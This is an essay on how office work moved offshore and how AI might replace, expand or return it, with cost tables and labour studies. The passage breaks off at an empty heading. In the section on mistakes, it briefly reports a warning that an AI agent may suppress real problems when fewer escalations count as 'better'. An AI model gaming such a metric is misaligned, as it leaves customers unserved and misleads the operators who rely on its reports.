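# Offshore knowledge work and remote labour in the age of AI

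## How office work moved abroad, and what would count as its return

Offshoring means having work done in another country. Manufacturers have done it since the 1960s. In the 1990s, companies in the United States and Britain began to offshore office work on a large scale, including answering customers' calls, processing insurance claims, keeping accounts and writing software. The industry that runs call centres and back offices for client firms is called business process outsourcing (BPO), and India and the Philippines became its two main locations. Its workers spend their days reading, writing, talking and typing at a screen, and artificial intelligence (AI) has become good at all of these tasks. People disagree about whether AI will replace the workers abroad, make them more useful to distant employers, create new jobs for them, or return some of their work to the countries it came from.

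### Offshoring and outsourcing

Offshoring means moving work to another country, while outsourcing means paying another company to do it, whether in the same country or abroad. Many people use the two words as synonyms, which causes confusion later on. *Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs* (Broecke, 2024), a paper for the OECD, sets them out in a grid, with location on one side and ownership on the other. Most of the examples below come from *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009).

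| | In the home country | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm's own staff** | A New York bank's analysts work at its head office | JP Morgan Chase's own staff in India analyse securities |
| **Another firm's staff** | Citigroup pays a US company to run a credit-card call centre in South Dakota | IBM moves a call centre to India and hires the Indian company Wipro to run it |

The right-hand column is offshoring and the bottom row is outsourcing. Only the IBM case is both. American Express belongs with JP Morgan because it owned its accounting centre in New Delhi, which had about 900 workers on three shifts when Knowledge at Wharton described it. A company that replaces its Indian contractor with its own office in Bangalore therefore stops outsourcing without bringing any jobs home.

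### How the work became portable

American firms first moved office work within the country. In the 1960s they began shifting back offices from big cities to small Midwestern towns, where wages were lower and accents neutral. Dossani and Kenney (2003), in *Lift and Shift*, put the likely savings at 20% to 30%, but firms soon ran out of people to hire in small towns. In the 1980s some credit-card processing went to the Caribbean. Information on paper had to be physically transported, so airlines flew used ticket stubs to Ireland or India for clerks to process.

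Several things then changed within about a decade, and Dossani and Kenney (2006), in *The Next Wave of Globalization*, trace how they fitted together. Firms scanned their paper documents. A management fashion called re-engineering led them to break each process into standard steps, with clear points where one worker could hand over to the next. Common software packages replaced systems that each company had built for itself, so a clerk in Bangalore could learn a skill that many employers wanted. India opened its state telephone monopoly to private competitors from 1999. During the internet boom, telecommunications carriers laid far more international fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, which helped to drive down the price of sending data, while the wage gap between countries remained wide.

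American Express set up the first back office of this kind in India in 1993, followed by British Airways in 1996 and General Electric in 1998. By 2003 General Electric employed more than 12,000 people there. NASSCOM, the Indian industry's trade body, estimated the direct cost of an employee at $10,354 a year in India and $55,598 in the United States. NASSCOM had an interest in making its members look good, but Dossani and Kenney, who interviewed managers at 46 firms, thought savings on that scale were real. Indian cities could also supply more workers than the Midwest. The median operation in their sample had 1,000 employees, compared with an average of under 400 for an American call centre. In the year to March 2003, employment in this work for overseas clients rose from 106,500 to 171,500.

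The Philippines followed a little later, also after deregulating its telephone industry. The Inquirer's *Timeline* reports that the American firm PeopleSupport moved its operations to Manila in 2001 and that Convergys, a large call-centre company, opened there in 2003. By 2010 the country had overtaken India in call-centre employment, with about 350,000 workers to India's 330,000, according to figures in the Philippine central bank's *Results of the Survey of IT-BPO Services, 2010*. India kept its lead in better-paid specialities such as accounting and medical transcription, as The Christian Science Monitor's *World's leading location for call centers?* reported in 2011.

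### What makes a task movable

A firm can send a task abroad when it can describe the task in writing, judge remotely whether it was done properly, and transfer the materials and the result electronically.

The hard part of moving office work abroad is often writing down how it is done. Much software support was easy to move because staff already worked through scripted decision trees. Dossani and Kenney contrast this with a job that is 70% database research and 30% talking to clients, where neither part can move unless someone can separate the two. Some complex back-office operations took a year to transfer, while an outbound call centre could be moved in a month. Judging the work from afar required trust, which Indian firms built by collecting international quality certificates and promising tight deadlines. Technicians might have to answer an important client's call within 15 minutes,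 and typists might have to return notes on an intensive-care patient within two hours. Firms could afford such promises because labour was cheap enough to keep spare staff for busy periods.

Difficult work is not necessarily harder to move abroad. Dossani and Kenney found that highly technical support for a corporate client could be easier to move than a simple call from a shopper, because the shopper's call depended more on conversational skill. General Electric's Indian staff soon included actuarial analysts and 40 medical doctors who evaluated insurance claims. Blinder and Krueger surveyed American workers about their jobs and found that routine work was no more offshorable than other work, and that the jobs of better-educated people were slightly more offshorable.

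### Blinder's forecast

Alan Blinder of Princeton did more than any other economist to quantify these observations. His *Fear of Offshoring* (2005), the long version of an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published the next year, distinguished personal services, such as surgery and janitorial work, which need someone present, from impersonal ones, such as typing and securities analysis, which workers can deliver electronically with little loss of quality. Fewer than a million American service jobs had gone abroad by then. Blinder guessed that the number of service jobs eventually at risk was two to three times the number of manufacturing jobs, for a total of 42–56 million jobs including manufacturing.

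He called that figure crude and set out to improve it. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, went through 817 occupations, using O*NET, a US database that describes what people in each occupation do, and put up to three questions to each:

1. Must the worker be at a particular place in the United States? If so, as with a child-care worker or a farmer, the job scores 0–25 on a scale of 100 and counts as immune.
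2. If not, must the worker be close to the rest of the work unit? A programmer or data-entry clerk need not be, and scores 76–100.
3. If the worker must be with the unit, must the whole unit be in the United States? A factory can move, so most factory jobs score 51–75. A radio announcer's station cannot, so the announcer scores 26–50.

The total depends on the cutoff. Counting every occupation at 51 or above gives 28.9 million jobs, or 22.2% of jobs in 2004. Lowering the cutoff to 37 gives 33.4 million (25.6%), and lowering it to 26 gives 37.8 million (29.0%). All three totals include factory jobs as well as office work.

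Blinder acknowledged that the scores were his and his assistant's judgement. He tried a purely mechanical index from the same database, but its ranking barely correlated with his own (0.16). He also hired a human-resources professional to score the occupations without seeing his results. The two agreed on whether a job could move in 587 of 799 cases, about 73%, though Blinder reports roughly 80%. Among the jobs both thought could move, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.38. This gives little support for the rank of any single occupation. The overall share of jobs that could move looks more reliable, since his later survey with Krueger used different methods and also put it at about 25%. Other researchers' estimates ranged from 11%, which counted only occupations where offshoring had begun or was planned, to 38%.

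Blinder estimated how many jobs could move abroad within "a decade or two", not how many would. Readers missed the distinction almost at once. ITIF's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), a think tank's attack on the original essay, summarised his thesis as one American job in three "being shipped overseas".

### What happened to those jobs

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), the economist Adam Ozimek matched Blinder's scores to census data for 414 occupations and found no relationship between an occupation's score and its job growth over the following decade. According to a press summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of 26 occupations rated "highly offshorable", the top group, had gained jobs and 11 had lost them, and together the 26 had shed fewer than 200,000 jobs. Blinder had noticed in 2007 that official job projections bore no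 relation to his index and had taken this as a reason to doubt the projections, but they turned out to be the better guide.

More people in the high-scoring jobs were, however, working from home within the United States, and the share had risen most where Blinder's scores were highest. The national share was still low, at 5.2% of workers in 2017, up from 3.3% in 2000. Ozimek interprets this to mean that Blinder was right about which work could leave the office but wrong about where it would go. Ozimek worked at the time for Upwork, an online marketplace for remote freelancers that had an interest in good news about remote work, but the job counts come from the Census Bureau.

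Broecke cites later evidence from another online marketplace that supports this. Every contract on it was remote, yet fewer than a third of the grant-writing jobs and 24% of the corporate-law jobs went to workers in another country. Language, culture and local knowledge still matter in remote work.

Ozimek's test measures only the net change in American jobs, so an occupation that sent 50,000 jobs abroad and created 60,000 at home would look healthy. It also doesn't capture pay. The Economic Policy Institute's *Characteristics of offshorable jobs* argues that the availability of workers abroad holds wages down even if no job moves, and Blinder had found that the 5.7 million most offshorable jobs paid about 14% less than education alone would predict. Blinder's two-decade horizon also runs to 2027. Since 2019 the pandemic has made remote work ordinary, and a new worry has emerged about "telemigration",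 in which people live in one country and work remotely in the offices of another.

Still, far fewer jobs moved than could have. Blinder's narrowest count of American jobs that could move was 28.9 million, while the call centres of India and the Philippines together employed about 680,000 people in 2010, for clients all over the world. In March 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published its own measure of which occupations AI threatens and cited this episode as a reason for humility.

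### Work that Blinder thought would stay

Blinder doubted that anyone would ever deliver a taxi driver's services over a long distance. To show what he meant by a personal service, he asked readers to imagine a waiter or police officer as a robot controlled by someone in India, and remarked that it was "not quite the same". Companies now pay people abroad for somewhat similar work. In teleoperation, a person at a distance directly controls a machine's movements. In remote assistance, the machine controls itself and the distant person only advises it when it is stuck. In data labelling, a third kind of new work, people produce, sort, rank or correct the examples from which AI systems learn. Much of this work never existed in rich countries. Blinder and Krueger had raised the same problem in manufacturing when they asked whether an American toy company that opens a factory in China without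 closing any at home has offshored jobs. It has if offshoring means having work done in another country, but there are no former American jobs to bring back.

### Four things that "reshoring" can mean

Some companies have brought offshore work back. The British energy company Powergen moved its call-centre work from Gurgaon, near Delhi, back to Britain and blamed poor service, according to *A Brief History of Call Center Pull-backs from India* in Dr. Dobb's. Apple decided at about the same time to close a three-month-old support operation in India, but the closure alone doesn't show who took over the calls, or whether anyone did. Such moves are usually called "reshoring", which is a loose term. Broecke's definition includes even a move to a neighbouring country, so an American firm that moved work from Bangalore to Mexico would count as reshoring even if it hired no one in the United States.

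A hypothetical American retailer closes its 100-seat call centre in Bangalore, which had one worker per seat. At NASSCOM's 2003 costs, which are old but adequate for this example, the retailer had been paying about $1.04 million a year to run it.

| What happens | Call-centre jobs in Bangalore | Call-centre jobs in the US | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs return | 0 | 100 | $5.56 million to American staff |
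| Tasks return with fewer jobs | 0 | 20 | $1.11 million to American staff, plus a software bill |
| Only spending returns | 0 | 0 | To an American software company |
| The work disappears | 0 | 0 | The retailer keeps nearly all of it |

In the first case the retailer hires 100 Americans and pays more than five times as much, so it needs a strong reason, such as Powergen's. In the second, software handles four calls in five and 20 Americans take the rest, for roughly what the whole Bangalore team used to cost. People usually mean this second case when they say that automation will bring work home. But 20 people in Bangalore would cost less, about $207,000. Software makes the return affordable, but the retailer still needs another reason to choose it, such as law, quality or customers' preference.

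In the third case, the retailer pays an American company for software that takes every call. Money that used to go abroad now stays in the country, and some of it pays engineers, but no American does the work that people in Bangalore did. In the fourth, the retailer rewrites the confusing invoice that prompted most of the calls, or the software becomes so cheap that its price hardly matters. Dossani and Kenney saw this on a small scale when firms preparing to transfer a process found steps they could drop.

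Only the first two cases are a return of work, meaning that people in the rich country do tasks that people abroad did before. In all four cases, 100 people in Bangalore have lost their jobs, so distinguishing between the cases also requires counting the people whom the retailer or its suppliers then hired at home to answer the phones.

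## The case that AI replaces offshore workers

Many investors and executives expect software to take the jobs of people like the hypothetical retailer's 100 workers in Bangalore, without anyone at home getting those jobs. They reason that companies sent abroad the tasks they could write instructions for, that such tasks are also the easiest to automate, and that AI now costs less than even a low wage. They expect the work to leave the offshore country and the money that paid for it to go to software and computing.

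Some people use the term "agent shore" for replacing offshore workers with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Lexi Reese, who runs the AI-monitoring company Lanai, says in LeadDev's *Is “agent-shoring” the end of software team offshoring?* (2026) that she thinks of "agent shore as the new offshore", only cheaper. She says her customers used to ask where to hire, and now ask whether some of the work needs staff at all.

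### From written procedure to software

Automating a process requires much the same written steps and checks as sending it abroad.

Companies seem to have favoured routine work when choosing what to move offshore. Blinder and Krueger found routine jobs no more offshorable than others, but they were measuring which jobs could move. In *The Task Composition of Offshoring by U.S. Multinationals*, Oldenski (2011) examined what American companies had moved to their own foreign affiliates. The more an input relied on routine tasks, the more likely they were to import it, even after Oldenski allowed for how feasible the move was. Her explanation is that unexpected problems arise more often in less routine work, and having managers at headquarters step in is expensive.

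Economists had already linked routine work to automation. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, a study of American jobs from 1960 to 1998, argues that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules and help people solve unfamiliar problems. Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, treat computers and low-wage workers abroad as two cheaper ways to do the same work that was disappearing in America.

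Analysts were predicting the end of offshoring on these grounds long before chatbots. Fersht and Slaby (2012), in *Robotic Automation Emerges as a Threat to Traditional Low-Cost Outsourcing*, put the yearly cost of an employee at $80,000 at home and $30,000 offshore, against $15,000 or less for a software "robot" built with tools from the British company Blue Prism. The robots needed unambiguous rules and few exceptions. An outsourcing company used one to check people's eligibility for a government benefit, cutting the time per case from 12 minutes to four. But the robot did only 49% of the process at launch and 70% after four more weeks of work, and the company thought 80% was the best target. Fourteen years later, overseas call-centre employment was still growing, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

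People who make this argument today say that the need to handle exceptions no longer protects offshore workers. Tan (2025), in *Unbundling the BPO*, points out that language models can read untidy documents, reconcile records and talk on the phone. Sequoia Capital's *Services* separates "intelligence", which means following rules however complex, from "judgement", which takes experience and taste. Medical billing is an example of intelligence, because translating a doctor's notes into codes from a standard set of about 70,000 is difficult but still a matter of rules.

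Sequoia Capital also gives a reason to expect AI to replace outsourced work before work done by employees. A company that outsources a task has accepted that outsiders can do it, has a separate budget for it and already pays for a result. It can switch from a contractor to an AI company by changing suppliers, without the reorganisation that replacing employees would require. This reasoning applies to contractors in any country, so an American contractor's call centre in South Dakota is at risk as well as Wipro's in India. It applies less to American Express's accountants in New Delhi, because they are employees.

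Companies may also have reasons other than cost to choose automation over offshoring. Stefano Puntoni of the Wharton School found that consumers react more angrily to layoffs caused by offshoring than to those caused by automation, as Knowledge at Wharton reports.

### Who makes the argument

Most of these people sell AI or invest in it. Sequoia Capital and Tan's employer, a16z, are venture capital firms, and both essays end by inviting founders of AI companies to get in touch. The investor Vinod Khosla told a summit in India that outsourcing firms could "almost completely disappear" within five years, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He is an investor in OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026). Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who said "I need less heads" after cutting 4,000 customer-service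 roles, sells AI agents to other companies.

Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues (2026) wrote *Agentic-first GBS* for PwC, a consultancy that sells its own agent platform. They describe an electric-vehicle company that automated part of its forecasting and accounts and so never had to consider sending that work abroad. Nobody abroad lost a job, so a count of offshore layoffs would miss cases like this.

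Some who make this case have less to gain from it. Patrick Husting, a software developer who had hired programmers abroad for 15 years, told LeadDev that AI "completely gets rid of offshore". When a programmer he had worked with for a decade asked for more projects, Husting had none to give him. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, has every reason to defend the industry, yet its *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026) accepts that AI is challenging a business built on scale and low cost.

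### The cost of a case

The price argument is easiest to test with a small calculation. The escalation share is the fraction of cases that an AI system hands over to a person. A company that uses AI with human backup pays, on average:

**cost per case = AI cost + escalation share × cost of a human case**

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI costs $0.50 a case, a worker abroad $2 and a worker at home $8. If workers at home handle the cases the AI escalates, AI is cheaper than an all-offshore service when it escalates less than 18.75% of cases (0.50 + 8 × the escalated share < 2). If workers abroad handle them, the threshold rises to 75%. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases when the AI escalates 10% of them.

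| Who handles the cases | Paid to the AI supplier | Paid for staff | Total | Human cases abroad | Human cases at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at home | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| People abroad | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| AI with backup at home | $500 | $800 | $1,300 | 0 | 100 |
| AI with backup abroad | $500 | $200 | $700 | 100 | 0 |

Bringing all the jobs home costs four times as much as leaving them abroad. Bringing the tasks home with fewer jobs saves $700 compared with the all-offshore service, but using AI with backup abroad saves another $600. A company that cares only about cost will therefore leave the last 100 cases abroad, as with the retailer's last 20 seats. People who ask only whether jobs return can easily overlook that the work stays abroad at a tenth of its former size.

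The argument can be right about the jobs but wrong about where most of the money goes. If the AI needs no backup, only a small part of the spending returns, and no jobs do. The company used to send $2,000 abroad and now pays $500 for software, perhaps to an American supplier. It keeps the other $1,500 or passes it on to customers as lower prices.

Better AI also makes backup at home more affordable. When the AI escalates 2% of cases, backup at home costs only $0.12 a case more than backup abroad, and a company might well pay that to please customers or a regulator. But doing so would bring home only 20 cases in every 1,000.

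Published figures give some idea of where real companies fall. Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per outcome, and Intercom does not charge for a conversation that Fin simply passes to staff. At that price and the example's wages, backup at home costs less than an all-offshore service if fewer than about 14% of cases go to staff. Tan reports that the start-up Decagon's agents resolve more than 80% of queries. If that means 20% go to staff, backup at home costs $2.10 a case at the example's prices, slightly more than the all-offshore service, and backup abroad costs $0.90.

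Kapoor and colleagues estimate that AI agents can do 25–40% of the tasks that companies typically send to their shared back offices. One of their clients used agents to review advertisements and cut its outsourcing bill for this work by 20% in the first year, with a goal of 70% by the third. These are sellers' figures, and they suggest that most offshore teams would become much smaller rather than disappear.

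### Mistakes and rising prices

The calculation assumes that the AI solves every case it keeps. If it passes 10% of cases to offshore staff, it saves $1.30 a case compared with the all-offshore service. But if it gets five more cases in every 100 wrong than the staff would, an average cost of $26 per mistake cancels the saving. The argument is therefore stronger for simple queries, such as opening hours, where a mistake costs almost nothing, than for insurance claims, where a wrong refusal can cost far more than $26.

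A low escalation share can also hide mistakes. Dave Trier of the software company ModelOp warns in Nearshore Americas that an AI agent may start suppressing real problems if it learns that fewer escalations are "better". Intercom counts a case as resolved when the customer asks for no more help after the last answer from its AI agent, Fin, but some of those customers may have given up.

The results at Klarna, a Swedish payments company, are hard to judge from outside. Its customer-service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, and the company said satisfaction held steady, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Its chief executive has since admitted the company focused too much on cost (CX Foundation, 2026).

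The price of AI may also rise. Gartner (2026), which sells research to customer-service managers, forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case, which is more than many offshore workers cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, suppliers to stop subsidising their prices, and companies to give AI harder cases that need more computing. Fin's price would have to triple to reach that level. If AI cost $3 a case in the example, it would cost more than the worker abroad but still much less than the worker at home. It would then threaten call centres in rich countries but not offshore ones.

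Offshoring has hidden costs too. *Location Strategy In The Age Of AI And Digital Agents* (de Pommerol, Toumi and colleagues) lists lower productivity, extra management time and time zone differences. If these raise the cost of an offshore case from $2 to $3, AI with backup at home costs less as long as fewer than about 31% of cases are escalated.

### More service at a lower price

Cheaper service may lead companies to offer more of it. Tan says that Decagon's clients now support users and products that were too expensive to support before, and expects AI to create entirely new markets (*How AI Is Unbundling the $300 Billion BPO Industry*, 2026). If the number of cases grows enough, offshore workers could be as busy as ever with the fraction that AI hands over.

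If 10% of cases are escalated to people abroad, the total number of cases would have to grow tenfold for them to handle 1,000 again. At $0.70 each, 10,000 cases would cost $7,000, or three and a half times what the company spends now. Gartner predicts that 10% of Fortune 500 companies will double their customer-service spending by 2030 to offer more personal service. Doubling the budget to $4,000 would pay for about 5,700 cases, of which people would handle 570.

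If the budget doubles and the human backup is offshore, people handle more than their original 1,000 cases when the AI escalates more than 25% of its cases. If the budget stays the same, they always handle fewer, because some of the money now pays for AI. Growing demand can therefore protect offshore jobs while AI still needs a lot of help, but this protection weakens as AI improves.

AI may meet some of the new demand itself, so more programming can get done without any more work going abroad. Husting used AI to rewrite part of his app for horse riders, a job he says he could hardly have justified paying anyone abroad to do.

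### The cases that are left

When a customer's problem did not fit the script, someone in the call centre had to work out what to do, and the written procedures seldom recorded this judgement. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with estimates of how "exposed" a job is to AI. These estimates usually average over the job's tasks, so two jobs can get the same score even if one depends on a single task that AI cannot do. A high score is therefore not a forecast of job losses.

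The cases that reach people are also harder than average. Contact Center Pipeline's *Do Offshore BPOs Have a Future?* mentions upset customers, possible fraud and requests with many legal requirements. Suppose these cases take twice as long, so that each costs $4 abroad and $16 at home. If 10% of cases are escalated, the service costs an average of $2.10 a case with backup at home, which is more than the all-offshore service, and $0.90 with backup abroad. The 100 remaining cases take as much work as 200 average ones, so counting cases overstates the loss of jobs.

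Oldenski's finding suggests the opposite, because American companies tended to keep work at home when it involved unusual problems that managers at headquarters had to help with. But in this example, a hard case costs $12 less abroad, so bringing the work home would save money only if distance added more than $12 in other costs per case. That is plausible for a disputed insurance claim but much less so for a lost parcel.

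Matt Watson, whose company supplies offshore engineers and so has an interest in continued demand for them, rejects the idea of agent-shoring altogether. In *Agent-Shoring Doesn’t Replace Offshore Developers*, he argues that agents make good developers more productive instead of replacing them, which could give companies a reason to hire more developers abroad.

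## The case that AI sends more work abroad

Watson's argument about developers fits a broader theory that the trade economist Richard Baldwin was working on before chatbots became popular. Baldwin thinks most office work has stayed in rich countries because working at a distance is awkward. AI makes it less awkward, so he expects companies to send more of this work abroad.

### Telemigration

Baldwin calls this telemigration, a theme of his 2019 book *The Globotics Upheaval*. In slides for the World Bank, he applies the term to freelancers, call centres and companies' own back offices, so it covers much of the offshoring of the past 30 years as well as the newer practice of hiring individual remote workers abroad.

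The theory is based on arbitrage (Baldwin, 2019, *Digital technology and telemigration*). Companies buy abroad when the cost difference between two countries exceeds the cost of trading. Goods can be shipped easily, but many services required the provider and customer to be in the same place, so large wage gaps remained. Then the pandemic showed how many people could work remotely. In November 2021, Baldwin said, "If you can do your job from home, be scared," because someone in India would do it for much less (Thier, 2023, *Remote work could be why you lose your job*).

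Baldwin's own attempt to measure the danger, with Dingel in *Telemigration and Development*, gave a less alarming answer. They used a standard gravity equation, which predicts that countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. They estimated it for business services among the G20 countries from 2005 to 2019, then calculated what would happen if India were a quarter closer to the United States. American imports of these services from India would rise by about 18%. They converted this into jobs by treating all spending on the imports as wages. At $2.34 an hour, the $11.1 billion that Americans spent in 2019 would pay for 2.38 million Indian workers, and the extra 18% for another 420,000. Canada, Brazil and China would each gain about 70,000 jobs or fewer. The 18% is an approximation, and the exact formula gives 23%, but either way the gain in jobs is small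 for a country with about half a billion workers. They also found no clear sign that distance had come to matter less over those years.

Baldwin and Dingel also noticed that jobs people can do from home tend to require subtle language, persuasion and social awareness. An American public relations specialist can work from anywhere, but someone in Hanoi may struggle to replace her. This may help explain why so few of the jobs on Blinder's list moved.

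Baldwin and Dingel had doubts about the gravity equation, however, because in it small changes in cost can have only small effects. So they built a second model, in which rich countries have a large lead in a few sophisticated services, such as finance and engineering, and a smaller, fairly even lead in the rest. While trading over distance is costly, hardly any of these other services are traded across borders. But because rich countries' lead is similar across them, many become worth moving abroad at about the same cost, and a small further fall in cost moves a large number at once. Baldwin and Dingel presented this as a possibility, not a forecast.

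Baldwin has sounded much more confident since generative AI arrived. In *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation*, Baldwin (2024) predicted a "global tidal wave of talent". He reasons that AI narrows the gap in quality between workers in rich and poor countries but not the gap in wages. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) expects something similar and writes of "virtual migrants" who serve customers in rich countries without leaving home.

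### When a task moves

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2008), in *Trading Tasks*, turned the arbitrage into a precise condition. They treated production as a long list of tasks, each of which a firm can do at home or abroad. A task moves abroad when:

**home wage > foreign wage × distance cost**

Moving a task abroad saves money when w > βt(i)w*, where w is the wage at home and w* is the wage abroad. The term βt(i) is the number of hours abroad needed to replace one hour at home, including extra time for explanations, supervision and repeated work. Its first factor, β, is the same for all tasks and falls as technology improves, and t(i) differs from task to task.

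With wages of $30 an hour at home and $6 abroad, a task moves abroad if its distance cost is below 5, the ratio of the two wages. The table shows four invented tasks, assuming that AI tools halve every distance cost. Each figure is the cost of the work that a worker in the home country does in an hour. The last column gives the cost of AI working alone, including checks and mistakes.

| Task | Worker at home | Worker abroad, before AI | Worker abroad, with AI tools | AI alone |
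|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying invoices into the accounts | $30 | $12 | $6 | $1 |
| Answering questions about bills | $30 | $24 | $12 | $8 |
| Settling a disputed bill by phone | $30 | $36 | $18 | $25 |
| Negotiating a major contract | $30 | $72 | $36 | $80 |

Before AI, the first two tasks go abroad. With AI tools, the disputed bill also goes abroad, because handling it there costs $18 instead of $36. The contract stays at home. Baldwin predicts this pattern.

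The firm's bill for the four tasks drops from $96 to $66, and $18 of that saving comes from the two tasks that were already abroad. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this a productivity effect. A firm with lower costs can expand and hire more people at home for the tasks that remain there, so cheaper offshoring can raise the wages of the workers whose tasks are easiest to move. But Rossi-Hansberg's *Lecture 4* describes two effects that can lower those wages. The goods these workers help to make may become cheaper, and people whose tasks have moved abroad may compete for the jobs that remain.

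When AI can also do tasks alone, a task goes abroad only if a worker there costs less than both the worker at home and the AI. In the example, AI does the first two tasks, the disputed bill goes abroad and the contract stays at home. Distance costs have halved and a task has left the rich country, as Baldwin expects, but workers abroad now do one task instead of two. If AI could settle the disputed bill for less than $18, they would do none, and no work would return to people at home in either case. Offshore employment therefore grows only if harder tasks arrive from rich countries faster than AI takes over the easier ones.

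AI also helps workers in the home country. If it sped everyone up equally, the comparison between the $30 worker and the $6 worker would stay the same, so Baldwin's theory depends on AI helping distant workers more.

### Translation and accents

A common language makes services much easier to trade. In Baldwin and Dingel's G20 estimates, pairs of countries with a common language trade about 49% more business services than similar pairs without one. In their sample of EU and OECD countries, the difference is only about 22%. Both figures may overstate how much trade translation software could add, because people who share a language often share customs and contacts too.

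Baldwin expects live speech translation to bring many more workers within reach of foreign employers, and he warns English speakers to prepare for "much tougher competition". IMA India, a business-research firm, reported from his 2026 briefing that he thinks translation will weaken the advantage India and the Philippines get from their English, and help parts of Latin America, Africa, China and Southeast Asia. Offshoring could grow overall while India and the Philippines lose some of it to new competitors.

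Translation is also a service that people abroad sell. Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, asked an AI model to rate how well generative AI could perform more than 2,700 skills, and English translation ranked near the top. So the same software that can help an accountant in Bogotá find American clients could also replace a translator.

Accent conversion deals with the narrower problem of customers and agents who both speak English but have trouble understanding each other. The software changes the agent's pronunciation during the call. CXM's *Krisp Expands Accent Conversion to British English, Targeting UK-Facing Offshore Operations* describes a version that gives agents in India, the Philippines and elsewhere a British accent. *Krisp Launches Customer Accent Conversion for Global Contact Centers* (Fisher, 2026) reports on another version that changes only what the agent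 hears. Outsourcing companies seem keen on the technology. DATAMARK's *Accent Neutralization in BPO* cites a trade publication's count that 12 of the 20 largest customer-service outsourcers have partnered with Sanas, a rival of Krisp.

Good evidence that accent conversion works is hard to find. Krisp, which sells the software, reports that one client, arrivia, increased its sales conversion rate by 26.1% and shortened calls by 4.4%. But arrivia also used Krisp's noise-cancelling software, so the figures don't isolate the effect of accent conversion. Vonage, which sells a similar product, admits that voices may sound slightly robotic. It says this is intentional because the aim is to help people understand each other, not to trick them.

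Some critics object to the aim itself. *Sanas's AI White Voice*, an academic critique, describes the product as making call-centre workers in poorer countries sound white and American. Akhilesh Agarwal, who worked in a Bangalore call centre for two years, called it "sugaring the pill" in an interview quoted in Language Log's *A new voice morphing application*. He doubted that anyone would neutralise a Scottish accent.

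Accent conversion also stops mattering if AI takes the call instead of an agent in Manila.

### Guidance for new staff

There is much better evidence on software that tells agents what to say. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied such software using data on 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The customers were small businesses in the United States, and a typical chat lasted about 40 minutes. Some agents worked for the company and others for its contractors. About 89% of the agents were outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines.

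The tool used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI that predates ChatGPT. The tool's developers trained the model further on customer-service chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The tool monitored each conversation, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore its suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two people ran the training sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times. The researchers could therefore compare changes in each agent's work with changes among agents who did not yet have the tool. Managers chose who went first, which could have inflated the measured gains if they picked agents who were already improving. But the gains were as large or larger when the researchers used the date each team first got the tool instead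 of each agent's own date.

Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems an hour, an increase of 0.30 on an average of 1.97. They finished chats faster and handled more at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed.

The gains varied widely with skill and experience. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain. Agents with less than a month in the job solved 0.7 more problems an hour, and those with over a year's experience gained nothing. On some measures of quality, the best and most experienced agents became slightly worse, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions instead of thinking of better answers.

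New agents who had the tool from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that others took eight to ten months to reach. Faster training is valuable in an industry where, by one estimate, 60% of agents leave each year. Agents also seem to have learned from the tool. After about three months with it, they finished chats faster than before, even when a technical fault cut off its suggestions. However, such faults were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

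The most direct support for Baldwin's theory comes from the agents' English. An AI model scored their chats for clarity and for how closely they resembled a native speaker's writing. Scores were already high, but the tool raised them further, with larger gains in the Philippines than in the United States. Customers also asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. The gains in speed, however, depended on an agent's skill and experience, so they favour offshoring mainly where the workers abroad are newer or less skilled than the people they would replace.

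A randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found a similar pattern. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, gave randomly chosen customer-service agents an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. On average, chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, with the largest gains among weaker agents, but customers came back with the same problem just as often. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, apparently because using the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once. Two of the six authors work for Alibaba, though the paper includes the unfavourable results as well as the good ones.

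Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025) compared workers at home with possible replacements abroad, which neither of the other studies did. They hired 100 American and 100 South African online workers and gave AI to half of each group. Everyone drafted an email, thought up an advertisement and analysed some sales figures. The Americans scored higher on every task, with and without AI, but AI helped the South Africans more, which narrowed the gap. The researchers then asked American workers to guess where each answer came from. The workers guessed correctly 60% of the time when the writer had worked without AI, and did no better than chance when the writer had used it. The researchers concluded that AI makes foreign remote workers more interchangeable with domestic ones.

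This is the comparison the theory needs, but the test was easy. All the workers had a university-level education and the tasks were short. Guessers who were right 60% of the time could barely tell the two groups apart to begin with. An employer would also want to know how a worker handles a confusing request, a late change or a difficult colleague.

### What remote workers earn across borders

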